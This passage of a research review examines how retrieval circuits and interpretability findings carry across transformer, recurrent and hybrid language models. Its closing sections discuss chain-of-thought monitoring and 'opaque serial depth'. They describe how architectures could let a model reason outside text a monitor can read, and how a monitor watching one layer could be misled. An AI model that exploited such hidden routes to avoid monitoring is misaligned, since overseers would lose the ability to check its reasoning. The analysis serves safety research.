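Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, argued that recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval in hybrid models. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park among essays of up to 4,096 tokens, then asked the models for the best thing to do in San Francisco. When they turned off all attention while the models generated their answers, retrieval fell to 0% in RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. Repeating the text and the question, which can help recurrent models, did not restore retrieval. Jamba needed only about 15% of its attention heads for near-perfect retrieval. Keeping only those heads lowered its MMLU score by six points, while removing all attention heads lowered it by about 42.

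They call the result "complete functional segregation", but they removed only attention. If the recurrent layers prepared the lookup and the attention layers carried it out, removing attention would also give 0%.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed each kind of layer in turn. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, MMLU fell from 48.9% to 25.0% without the recurrent layers and to 21.4% without attention, and the score on school mathematics fell from 35% to zero in both cases. However, removing the same number of layers at random lowered average accuracy by nearly the same amount, so at this scale the benchmarks mostly show that the model is damaged, whichever layers are removed. Perplexity did distinguish the two kinds of layer, rising from 7.6 to 625 without attention and to about 268,000 without the recurrent layers. *Balancing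 Memory Pathways* (2026) reports a similar contrast in Qwen3.5, where attention contributes more to answering questions from a text and recurrence contributes more to predicting text.

Swapping memories is less destructive than deleting layers. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B two contexts, each with its own small dictionary and an instruction to answer only in a certain language. They then combined the stored attention keys and values from the first context with the recurrent state from the second and asked a question. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the first context's dictionary, in the language the second context required.

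In a related test, Afendulev and colleagues kept the attention memory of an instruction to answer in French but reset the recurrent state. The model answered "French" when asked which language it should use, but it answered ordinary questions in English. So exact items come from the attention memory, while the recurrent state has more influence on how the model responds. But the researchers swapped only the model's stored context, so the recurrent layers still processed the question as usual and could have been helping with the lookup.

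### The encode and address blocks

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found that they do help. Each prompt contains eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", followed by a question about one key's value. The prompt starts the answer, so if the key is "mango", the model only has to supply "wood" as the next token. The four models in the main study, two from the Qwen3.5 family and two from Granite 4.0, got at least 99% right in the main prompt format.

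Most of the detailed work concerns Qwen3.5-9B, whose 32 layers form eight blocks of three recurrent layers, with a softmax layer after each block. Zeng and colleagues first cut the model off at different depths. It could not retrieve anything until they included layer 19, a softmax layer they call the reader. They then tested the recurrent blocks in two ways. Removal sets a block's recurrent output to zero at every position. Transplant is an interchange intervention between two prompts that have the same dictionary but ask about different keys. It copies the block's output at the final position from one prompt's run into the other's, and it succeeds if the model then answers the question from the prompt that supplied the output.

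The removal and transplant tests identify different blocks. Removing the first block reduced accuracy to 0.01, but transplanting it never changed the answer. Removing the fifth block, just before the reader, left accuracy at 1.00, but transplanting it redirected the answer in 99% of cases, and in 97% and 98% of cases in two other prompt formats. Transplanting any other block had no effect.

Zeng and colleagues call the first the encode block. When they replaced it with a fixed linear map applied to each token separately, accuracy on this task stayed at 1.00, although perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.6 to 44.7. Retrieval therefore needs only a version of each token's identity that later layers can use, not the block's recurrence. A researcher who only removed the block would have mistaken it for the centre of the circuit.

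The address block, which comes just before the reader, determines what the reader looks for. When Zeng and colleagues computed the reader's queries without this block, the reader put the most weight on the right entry in only about half of the prompts. When they computed its keys without the block, it did so in every prompt. The information comes from the block's recurrent state. When they copied that state from one run to the other just before the last token and let the model process the last token itself, the answer was redirected in 99% of cases. Copying the block's input at the last token instead never redirected it. The last token is only a formatting mark, so the recurrent state has to carry the information about which key the question named.

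This fits the earlier experiments. Without attention, nothing can read the address, so retrieval drops to zero. In the memory swaps, the address formed while the model processed the question, a stage that Afendulev and colleagues did not alter. But recurrent layers do contribute, since removing the address block reduced accuracy to 0.13 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in Granite 4.0-1B, even with every softmax layer in place.

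Removing the address block from Qwen3.5-9B cut the layer 19 reader's attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered correctly because softmax layers 23 and 27 retrieved the answer instead. If engineers at the company with the password monitor removed the address block and watched only layer 19, they would see attention to the password almost vanish while the model kept repeating it.

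### Recurrent layers that also retrieve

Kale and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using two-step questions. For example, the model might have to locate a ball, given that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden. It has to identify the key, Alice, before it can look up the location. The researchers replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers at the final token with outputs from a prompt whose key was Bob, which partly shifted the lookup to Bob's location. This worked in four hybrids, including RecurrentGemma-9B, one of the models in which Michalak and Abreu had seen no recurrent contribution. Attention then used the key to retrieve the answer. In Nemotron-H-8B, four attention layers accounted for 95% of the rise in the answer's score.

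Recurrent layers can also do some of that second step, however. Some of them come after the last attention layer, so they can't pass anything back to it. Kale and colleagues replaced the memory of these layers with one from a prompt in which Alice and Bob had exchanged places. In four of seven hybrids, this raised the odds of the exchanged place against the original answer or a neutral one by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. The effect was usually too small to change the model's top answer, but it means that these layers can look things up by key in their own state.

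Architecture does not determine which models do this. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 does, but Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 does not, even though Nvidia made the smaller model by pruning and distilling the larger one. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) suggests one way such differences could arise. Both kinds of layer gradually learn to retrieve during training, and whichever learns first reduces the errors the other would have learned from. The division of labour in a trained hybrid may therefore depend partly on which kind of layer learned to retrieve first.

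### Moving a block between models

If address blocks in different models do the same job, one should be able to replace another. Zeng and colleagues tried this between Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2. The two families trained independently, so the same direction in their activation spaces need not mean the same thing. To translate between them, the researchers collected pairs of activations, $a_i$ from one model and $b_i$ from the other, and fitted a linear map by ridge regression. In its standard form this means choosing the matrix $W$ that minimises

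$$\sum_i\|Wa_i-b_i\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2,$$

where the second term keeps the entries of $W$ small. They did not change either model's own weights.

They first moved only the block's output. One model read a question about one key, and they translated its address and inserted it into the other model, which was reading a question about a different key. Then they moved the whole block, which had to process the receiving model's own sequence, with linear maps joining it to the layers on either side. The results in the main prompt format were:

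| Donor → receiver | Answers redirected by donor's output | Accuracy with block removed | Accuracy with donor's block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite 4.0-1B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Granite 4.0-1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite 4.0-7B | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Granite 4.0-7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

Two controls test whether the linear maps alone could explain the successful replacements. One replaces the block with a linear map applied to each token separately. The other inserts the donor's block but sets its recurrent outputs to zero, leaving only its feed-forward parts. Neither control exceeded 0.30 in any of the four pairings, so the successful replacements depended on the donor's recurrence.

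The last pairing mostly failed. Granite 4.0-7B retrieves with two readers, each with its own address block, whereas Qwen3.5-9B relies mainly on one block. Zeng and colleagues could put Qwen's block into both places in Granite, but to move Granite's two blocks into Qwen, they had to run them one after the other without the softmax layer that normally separates them. They also cut Qwen off after layer 19 so that later readers couldn't compensate. This shortened model scored 0.75 before the removal, and Granite's blocks recovered only about a quarter of the resulting loss.

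Transfer is not guaranteed to succeed even in the easier case of models from the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that linear maps can carry probes and steering vectors between language models of different sizes, but only within one family. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) describes a failed attempt to move activations between two models of the same family.

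### What a successful transplant proves

The replacements show that the two address blocks can fill the same role. Each takes a sequence containing a question and outputs a vector from which a softmax layer can form the right query. This result concerns an intermediate step, so it goes beyond showing that the two models give the same answers.

It is much weaker evidence of how the blocks work inside. In the smaller pair, three Gated DeltaNet layers replaced nine Mamba-2 layers. No layer of the Qwen block could redirect the answer by itself, but one layer of the Granite block did so in 93% of cases. The blocks therefore match only as wholes. In principle, even a lookup table with one neuron for each possible question could pass the output test.

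Zeng and colleagues drew their keys from a list of 22 words. A map fitted on prompts with those words might translate them one by one without capturing any general correspondence. It could then fail on new words, as the flexible alignment maps did on unfamiliar names. Testing the transplants on keys absent from the fitting data would show whether the two models represent addresses similarly beyond those 22 words.

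Both address blocks in the experiment are recurrent, and the receiving model's own softmax attention always performs the lookup, so the experiment doesn't test transfer between attention and recurrence. The result supports carrying an explanation from one recurrent design to another, but it doesn't show that a recurrent layer could replace the attention layer that performs the lookup.

Bick and colleagues moved components from Llama-3.1-8B into a recurrent copy of it. They built the copy by training each Mamba-2 layer separately to reproduce the output of the corresponding transformer layer. The copy scored 64% on knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, against Llama's 67%. They then put the original layers back one at a time without further training. Most replacements made little difference or did harm, but restoring layer 17, which contains the aggregate heads, raised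 the MMLU score to 50%. Swapping in a single head from that layer raised it to 44%. The transplant helped because the recurrent layer, though trained to match the attention layer's output, had not learned its most important function.

*NinaXander* (2026) instead connects frozen recurrent models and transformers through a shared latent space, converting the representation once at an intermediate layer. Even if the combination performs well, this shows only that one model can use what the other has computed. The two models could still compute it in different ways.

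### How the circuit changes with size

The address circuit also varies within a single family. Zeng and colleagues examined six Qwen3.5 models, all with three recurrent layers for each softmax layer. The last model in the table is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

| Qwen3.5 model | Address blocks | Accuracy without them | Answers redirected by transplant |
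|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In the four smaller models, one address block guides three readers, because the first reader passes its influence to the next. In the two largest, that link is missing and different blocks guide different readers. Transplanting any one block no longer changes the answer, so the researchers had to transplant them all together. Someone who ran the 9B experiment unchanged on the 27B model would wrongly conclude that recurrent layers had stopped providing the address.

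The looser description, in which recurrent layers build the query and attention does the lookup, holds for all six models. A description that names one block and one reader does not carry over from the 9-billion-parameter model to the 27-billion-parameter one, even though both have the same kinds of layer in the same ratio. Two models of different architectures can therefore have more similar retrieval circuits than two sizes of one model.

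### Different sets of heads with similar effects

These comparisons assume that researchers can identify the parts that matter in each model. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) shows how unreliable this can be in Mamba-2. Jiang and Zhang studied the gate that controls how strongly each token writes to the recurrent state. The gate responds unusually strongly to boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the start-of-text marker, a pattern they call the state sink.

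The researchers selected one set of heads for their specific response to the start marker and another for having the highest activation. In a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the two sets of 254 heads had only 13 in common. Silencing the first set raised the loss on the first eight tokens of the text by 1.70 nats more than silencing random heads did, and silencing the second raised it by 2.40 nats more. (Each extra nat divides the typical probability of the right token by about 2.7.) Researchers who used only one of these methods could have presented the resulting set as the circuit.

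The heads that the two sets don't share differ in their effects, however. When Jiang and Zhang left the 13 shared heads intact, ablating the rest of the first set still raised the loss by 0.82 nats, but ablating the rest of the second had no clear effect. Most of the second set's effect on these tokens thus came from the shared heads. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the loss rose only when the rest of the second set was ablated. For predicting line breaks in the larger model, ablating either remainder raised the loss. Which heads belong to the circuit therefore depends on the selection method, the model's size and the choice of tokens.

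The heads were selected by their gate's response to the input, but that response explained little of their importance. Changing it altered the loss by at most 0.16 nats, whereas silencing the same heads' outputs altered the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Silencing the first set of heads also reduced retrieval of a hidden sentence from 30 successes in 30 trials to none, while silencing a random set of the same size did no harm. In the original Mamba, where each channel has its own gate, the channels that responded to the start marker did depend on the gate for much of their effect, so the selection method worked there but was misleading on the next version.

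Here a language model shows the same non-uniqueness as small networks with many valid circuits. Jiang and Zhang recommend selecting heads by a second method and then silencing the heads that appear in only one of the two sets. They did not test hybrids, but Granite 4.0 and Nemotron-H both contain Mamba-2 layers, so any list of important recurrent heads in those models would need the same check.

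## Shared features without shared computation

Finding a circuit takes many interventions on a model, whereas comparing activations takes little more than running two models on the same text. Much of the evidence for universality is therefore about activations. The best-known claim of this kind is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, whatever their architecture or training data. Some researchers go further and infer from similar activations that circuits, or the methods for finding them, will carry over between models. If that inference were sound, it would establish the third step of the four-step argument without a search for the circuit in the second model.

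### What similar activations leave open

A common measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers run two models on the same inputs and collect the activations in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and every column shifted to average zero. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two sets of activations are the same apart from rotation and overall scale.

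Three tiny networks show that CKA does not reliably indicate whether two networks compute the same function. Each receives two uncorrelated inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with equal variance. An adder holds $(x_1,x_2)$ in its hidden layer and outputs the sum. A rescaled adder holds $(10x_1,x_2)$ and divides the first entry by 10 before adding the second. A subtractor holds $(x_1,x_2)$ and outputs the difference. The two adders compute the same function but have a CKA of only 0.71, while the first adder and the subtractor compute different functions but have a CKA of 1.

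Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that networks with two linear layers have this freedom in general. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights, then $QW_1$ and $W_2Q^{-1}$ give the same outputs for any invertible matrix $Q$. For a network that places items in a hierarchy, they choose weights that arrange the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's answers. The freedom shrinks if the network must keep working when its weights change slightly at random, because the similarities between hidden activations then have to reflect the task. Neither noise in the inputs nor good generalisation has that effect. So when trained networks have similar activations, a shared need for robustness to weight changes could be part of the reason.

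Networks' activations can also differ more than their computations do. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent architectures on three tasks. The geometry of their activations varied considerably with architecture, but the arrangement of their fixed points, the states that an update leaves unchanged, varied far less.

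### Number features that look the same

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a feature that seems to be universal. They applied a Fourier transform along the number line to the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, which are the vectors a model looks up for those tokens before any layer processes them. The power at period $T$ measures how strongly the vectors repeat every $T$ numbers. It spiked at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in Mamba, in Kimi's hybrid model, and in word vectors that predate these models. Even the counts of each number in the training text had the same spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

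A spike at period 10 suggests that a model represents a number's last digit. To check, Fu and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict $n \bmod T$ from the embedding of $n$, and scored it so that guessing gives 0 and perfect prediction gives 100:

$$\kappa=100\cdot\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}.$$

At period 10, a score of 85 means that the probe gets the last digit right for about 87% of numbers. Fu and colleagues trained networks of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, with these results:

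| System | Probe score at period 10 |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 78 |
| Mamba-2 | 77 |
| word2vec (word vectors) | 29 |
| LSTM | about 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 39 |
| Number frequencies alone | about 0 |

The LSTM has a larger spike at period 10 than the transformer, yet a linear probe recovers nothing about the last digit from its embeddings. The LSTM used a different training algorithm from the top three networks in the table, but this difference can't explain the probe result. With the LSTM's algorithm, the transformer still scores 72, Gated DeltaNet 70 and Mamba-2 80.

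### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues explain the gap with a theorem. Group the $N$ numbers by their remainder $r$, and let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding in each group and $\mu$ the average over all numbers. The total power $\Phi_T$ at period $T$ and its harmonics then satisfies

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N}=\frac1T\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\|\mu_r-\mu\|^2 .$$

If the power at the period is zero, all the group averages coincide, and a logistic-regression probe like theirs does no better than chance. Some power is therefore necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because the formula doesn't account for how far individual numbers lie from their group's average.

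In an example adapted from their proof, each embedding is a single number, equal to the last digit plus 0.01 times the hundreds digit. Then 437 sits at 7.04, every number that ends in 7 lies between 7.00 and 7.09, and a linear probe reads the last digit perfectly. If the hundreds digit is multiplied by 10 instead of 0.01, 437 moves to 47, and the numbers that end in 7 are scattered over 7, 17, 27 and so on up to 97, with numbers with other last digits in between. A linear probe can only cut the line into ten intervals, one for each digit, so it gets at most 19% right. But the ten group averages are still one unit apart, so the power at period 10 hasn't changed, and it is still about 100 times the power of neighbouring frequencies. By the theorem, a suitable choice of embeddings can push accuracy arbitrarily close to chance, however large the power.

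Real embeddings in these models have 1,024 entries, which lets a probe search for a direction $v$ along which the last digit matters a lot and everything else matters little. With $S_B$ for the scatter between groups and $S_W$ for the scatter within them, the best achievable ratio is

$$\max_v\ \frac{v^\top S_B\,v}{v^\top S_W\,v}.$$

This ratio is two orders of magnitude smaller for the LSTM than for the transformer. The LSTM's periodic signal lies along directions in which numbers with the same last digit also differ widely.

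Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, partly fix this. With them, the 12-layer LSTM rose from chance to 85 at period 2 and to 39 at period 10. Recurrence itself was evidently not the obstacle, since Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are also recurrent.

The training data also matter. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random draw from the overall number frequencies, a transformer trained on the result had the same spikes, but its probe score was at chance. When they swapped in runs of numbers from other documents, the score was 29. So the frequencies alone are enough to produce the spikes, but whether a probe can read the digits depends on the contexts in which numbers appear.

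A shared spike therefore doesn't show whether two models use the same circuits, or even what information is easy to read in them. A shared probe score shows a little more. Among larger pretrained models, Mamba-2.8B scores 99.9 at period 10 and Llama-3-8B scores 100, so a linear map can find the last digit in either. Fu and colleagues did not intervene to test whether later layers use such a map. One of their experiments gives reason for caution, because a transformer trained only on sums below 1,000 learned to add pairs it had not seen even though remainders were nearly unreadable in its embeddings.

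Networks can also arrange the same readable information differently. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained networks on sequences that five hidden processes generated together. Transformers gave each process about two dimensions of its own, roughly ten in all, where a joint representation would need 242. Narrow recurrent networks closely matched this. In wider ones, and in LSTMs at smaller widths, the variance dropped off less sharply after ten dimensions. Linear maps recovered all five processes from every network, so probing would not have revealed the difference, though trying to edit one process without disturbing the others might well have.

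### Modular addition in a recurrent network

Sometimes the agreement goes deeper. Small transformers trained on modular addition learn a Fourier strategy, and Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found it in a simple recurrent network trained to add modulo 113. The network represents a number $a$ by points on several circles, $(\cos\omega_k a,\ \sin\omega_k a)$ with $\omega_k=2\pi k/113$. It combines two numbers by identities such as

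$$\cos\omega_k(a+b)=\cos\omega_k a\,\cos\omega_k b-\sin\omega_k a\,\sin\omega_k b,$$

and gives each possible answer $c$ a score that grows with $\cos\omega_k(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. With one frequency, the best wrong answer comes within 0.002 of the right one. Several frequencies together separate them better, and this network used six.

Rangamani removed frequencies from the output matrix, which turns the final state into an answer. Removing any single frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing them cumulatively gave:

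| Frequencies removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 100 | 100 | 87.3 | 28.3 | 6.2 | 0.9 |

The last figure is chance accuracy. This is causal evidence, but it is weaker than it looks because the output matrix has only twelve significant directions, two for each frequency. Removing all six frequencies therefore removes nearly everything the matrix can express, and accuracy would have collapsed whatever algorithm the network used. The final state provides better evidence. Its components match combinations of $\cos\omega_k(a+b)$ and $\sin\omega_k(a+b)$ to within 2%, so the network has computed the right quantities by the last step.

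How the recurrence multiplies the cosines is still unknown. In the earlier layers, Rangamani could not remove one frequency without weakening others. A more precise test would be to rotate each circle in the state after the first number by the angle that corresponds to 5. If the recurrence uses the circles as the strategy requires, the answer should increase by 5.

Two networks could share every feature and still use different algorithms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported two kinds of network that both have circular embeddings but compute with them differently. The Clock multiplies, while the Pizza needs only an absolute value. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, dispute this distinction and describe both as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem,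 which breaks a calculation into smaller ones. *On the geometry and topology of representations* goes further and concludes that the Clock's representation does not arise in practice. Rangamani compared the recurrent network to the transformer's Clock strategy, so whether the two architectures use the same algorithm depends partly on which account of transformers is correct.

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) constructs two networks that add many numbers using the same Fourier features but group the additions differently. Given four numbers, the recurrent network computes $((a+b)+c)+d$ and the deep feed-forward network computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. Comparing only their features would not distinguish these computations. Yet the partial sum $c+d$ exists only in the feed-forward network, so an interchange intervention on it has no target in the recurrent one. The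 paper's experiments offer only partial evidence that trained recurrent networks resemble the constructed one.

### Matching the dictionaries of Mamba and Pythia

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared features wholesale. They applied sparse autoencoders to a middle layer of Mamba-130M and of Pythia-70M and recorded which features were active on each of 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each Mamba feature $m$ they searched for the Pythia feature $p$ with the highest Jaccard similarity,

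$$J(m,p)=\frac{\text{tokens on which both are active}}{\text{tokens on which at least one is active}}.$$

All but three of the 12,288 Mamba features had a partner above 0.35, the threshold for counting as aligned. Nagaraj and colleagues infer that methods developed on transformers, including circuit analysis, will probably carry over well to state space models.

The 99.98% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the highest similarity for any feature was 0.41. For two features that are active equally often, a score of 0.41 means each is active on only about 58% of the tokens that activate the other. The threshold came from the observed range of scores (0.23 to 0.41), not from an independent standard.

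It is also unclear how similar two features would be by chance. Two unrelated features that are each active on a share $q$ of tokens have an expected similarity of about $q/(2-q)$, which reaches 0.35 when $q$ is 52%. Sparse features should be active far less often than that, but the study counted any activation above zero, so the measured share could be that high. Nearly every score falls between 0.35 and 0.41, which is odd because one would expect some close matches and some poor ones. Nagaraj and colleagues leave a comparison with random pairs to future work, and the scores are hard to interpret without it.

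They do acknowledge that the dictionaries differ in size. Pythia's has 32,768 features, which gives each Mamba feature many chances at a high-scoring match. Mamba's smaller dictionary may also combine unrelated patterns in one feature. That affects their main example of a difference, a Mamba feature that responds to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capitals in foreign words. Its closest Pythia match responds only to line breaks after times in tables. They suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state causes the mixing, but a small dictionary could also cause it.

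Even perfect matches would not support the inference about circuits. Jaccard similarity compares when features are active, but a circuit also includes what each feature is computed from and what it affects. Wang and colleagues found well-matched features in Mamba and Pythia, and their later interventions on the same Mamba model showed that it stores a pair one token later than a transformer would. Circuit methods do work on Mamba, but researchers learned this by trying them, and some methods had to be changed first.

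### Similarity before and after a decision

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that language models' activations were similar mainly in earlier layers. They gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and recorded activations at the last token of each problem. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models.

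They infer from this that findings about circuits that process the input, such as induction heads and factual recall, should generalise across architectures, while findings about late reasoning circuits probably won't. However, the models are all transformers, so the numbers can't support a claim about recurrent models.

A control in the same study undermines the first half of the inference even for transformers. Randomly initialised models had an average CKA of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 of their trained counterparts, even though untrained transformers have no induction heads. A CKA of 0.875 is therefore no evidence that two trained models share a circuit. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), though the reverse was true for mathematics. Activations at the last token are weak evidence about induction in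 particular, because the first of its two steps happens earlier in the text, at the value's position.

High baselines are a general problem with such scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for the inflation caused by network width and by searching many layers for the best match. After the correction, most of the evidence for convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but models still agreed on which inputs are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that these measures differ in more than scale, since some compare distances and others compare only which inputs are near each other. Agreement on neighbours is evidence that models group inputs alike, but, like CKA, it does not show which steps produce the grouping.

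The second half of Usama and Chang's inference is also weak, because low similarity after the decision point doesn't establish that the computations differ, as the two adders illustrate. The value of 0.274 is also hard to reconcile with another measurement in the paper, a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. And the dividing layer may not be where a model decides. When Usama and Chang removed the probe directions that best predicted correctness, only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed, so the models hardly relied on those directions.

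Interventions give more direct evidence, and the results don't match Usama and Chang's division between circuits that should transfer and circuits that shouldn't. They expect induction to transfer, but Mamba usually completes it within one layer, while a transformer needs two. Copying the right name also depends on processing the input, yet GPT-2 and Pythia, both transformers, had an average congruity of only 0.13 on that task.

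## Which safety claims survive a change of architecture

The fourth step of the argument is that a safety claim does not rely on any details below the level at which two networks share a mechanism. Whether this is true depends on what the claim is about: what a model does, which tools work on it, what it represents, or which parts carry a piece of information to its output.

### Four kinds of claim

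| Kind of claim | Example | Steps needed to infer it from emulation | What would refute it in the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model never repeats a password | None, if the outputs are in fact equal | One document after which it repeats a password |
| Method | Steering works on any architecture | None | A well-tuned attempt that fails |
| Content | The model represents which strings are passwords | 1 to 3, for that one variable | Fair tests that find no such variable, or none that affects the output |
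| Pathway | Passwords reach the output only through two heads | All four | One other route |

Claims about a model's behaviour don't depend on how it works inside, but an emulation proof can't support them, so someone has to test the new model. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's documentation of GPT-6 Astra for the claim that frontier models have "reasonably strong control over their chains-of-thought", the text in which they work through a problem before answering. It cites the same document for a property that did not carry over from OpenAI's earlier models, whose chains of thought are substantially easier to monitor than Astra's.

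Barez and colleagues see signs that "at least a few mechanistic interpretability techniques can transfer outside of transformers". This cautious claim is about methods, which need only something to act on in the new architecture. Steering, for example, adds a vector to the residual stream, and Mamba also has a residual stream.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) make a content claim in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* when they write that the Chinese model Qwen3-8B "possesses a specific, distinct direction" for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) gives two tests for a direction said to control a behaviour. Adding the direction to the activations should produce the behaviour, and removing it should suppress the behaviour. Content claims are easier to confirm than to refute. If no linear direction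 passes these tests, the model may still encode the variable nonlinearly, and a search with unrestricted alignment maps can't settle whether it does, because such a search would find the variable in almost any network.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make a pathway claim about transformers: "sufficiently long serial cognition must pass through the chain of thought". Serial cognition here means reasoning in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

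### Why one extra route is enough

Researchers can confirm a content claim by finding one direction that works. To confirm a pathway claim, they also have to check the rest of the network, because the claim is false if any part it doesn't name carries the information.

Suppose a fact reaches the output only through a set of components $S$. Take an input $x$ and a copy $x'$ in which only the fact is different. If a researcher runs the network on $x'$ but holds $S$ at its values from the run on $x$, written $h_S(x)$, the output should be the same as for $x$:

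$$f\big(x'_{[S\leftarrow h_S(x)]}\big)=f(x)\quad\text{for every such pair } x,x'.$$

One pair that breaks this equation refutes the claim. In practice researchers use a score $M$ for the output and calculate the share of the fact's effect that $S$ carries:

$$r=\frac{M\big(f(x'_{[S\leftarrow h_S(x)]})\big)-M\big(f(x')\big)}{M\big(f(x)\big)-M\big(f(x')\big)}.$$

$r$ is 1 if $S$ carries all of the fact and 0 if it carries none of it. Simply removing $S$ is a weaker test, because other parts may carry some of the fact even if the answer disappears.

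Even an $r$ of 1 on every tested input does not rule out other routes. Two of them may cancel, for example if one raises the score by 3 and the other lowers it by 3. A backup may act only when $S$ fails, as in Qwen3.5-9B, where later attention layers retrieved the answer when the usual layer could not. The model may also use a different route on an untested input, such as a longer document.

A new architecture often adds new routes for information. A transformer moves information between tokens only through attention, while a hybrid with Mamba layers can also use their convolutions and recurrent states. So even if every old component kept its function, a new one could make the pathway claim false.

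### Readable reasoning as a pathway claim

Most pathway claims come from experiments on trained weights, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive theirs from the architecture. While a transformer computes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and it can return to an early layer only through a token the model writes. A model that needs more sequential steps than its layers allow must therefore write intermediate results into its chain of thought, where a monitor can read them.

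They call the relevant quantity opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations that doesn't pass through something people can read. For $L$ layers, activations of width $D$ and a text of $T$ tokens, it grows as follows:

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer | $L(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | $(L+T)\log D$ |
| Transformer that feeds its hidden state back to itself for $T_c$ steps | $L\,T_c(\log T+\log D)$ |

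Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that Gemma 3 27B, a transformer from Google, has a depth of at most 11,662 operations at the longest text it accepts. Doubling the length of the text raises this bound by only 20. But in a recurrent network, every further token can add to the depth, and the researchers suggest that developers may want to avoid such architectures.

Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reach a milder conclusion about Mamba, because its recurrence has an equivalent parallel form. With $b_t$ for the new input to the state, the update is $h_t=A_th_{t-1}+b_t$, and two updates in a row amount to a single one:

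$$h_{t+1}=(A_{t+1}A_t)\,h_{t-1}+(A_{t+1}b_t+b_{t+1}).$$

A computer can merge Mamba's updates in neighbouring pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, so a million updates take about 20 rounds. Opaque serial depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the function, so Mamba's is only moderately greater than a transformer's, even when Mamba runs one token at a time.

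In this case, an exact rewriting carries a safety claim from one form of a model to another because the claim depends only on the function the model computes. The merging doesn't work for a nonlinear update like the LSTM's. It works for DeltaNet-style layers, but less efficiently, and Sheffield and colleagues find the resulting depth of Kimi K3 "somewhat concerning".

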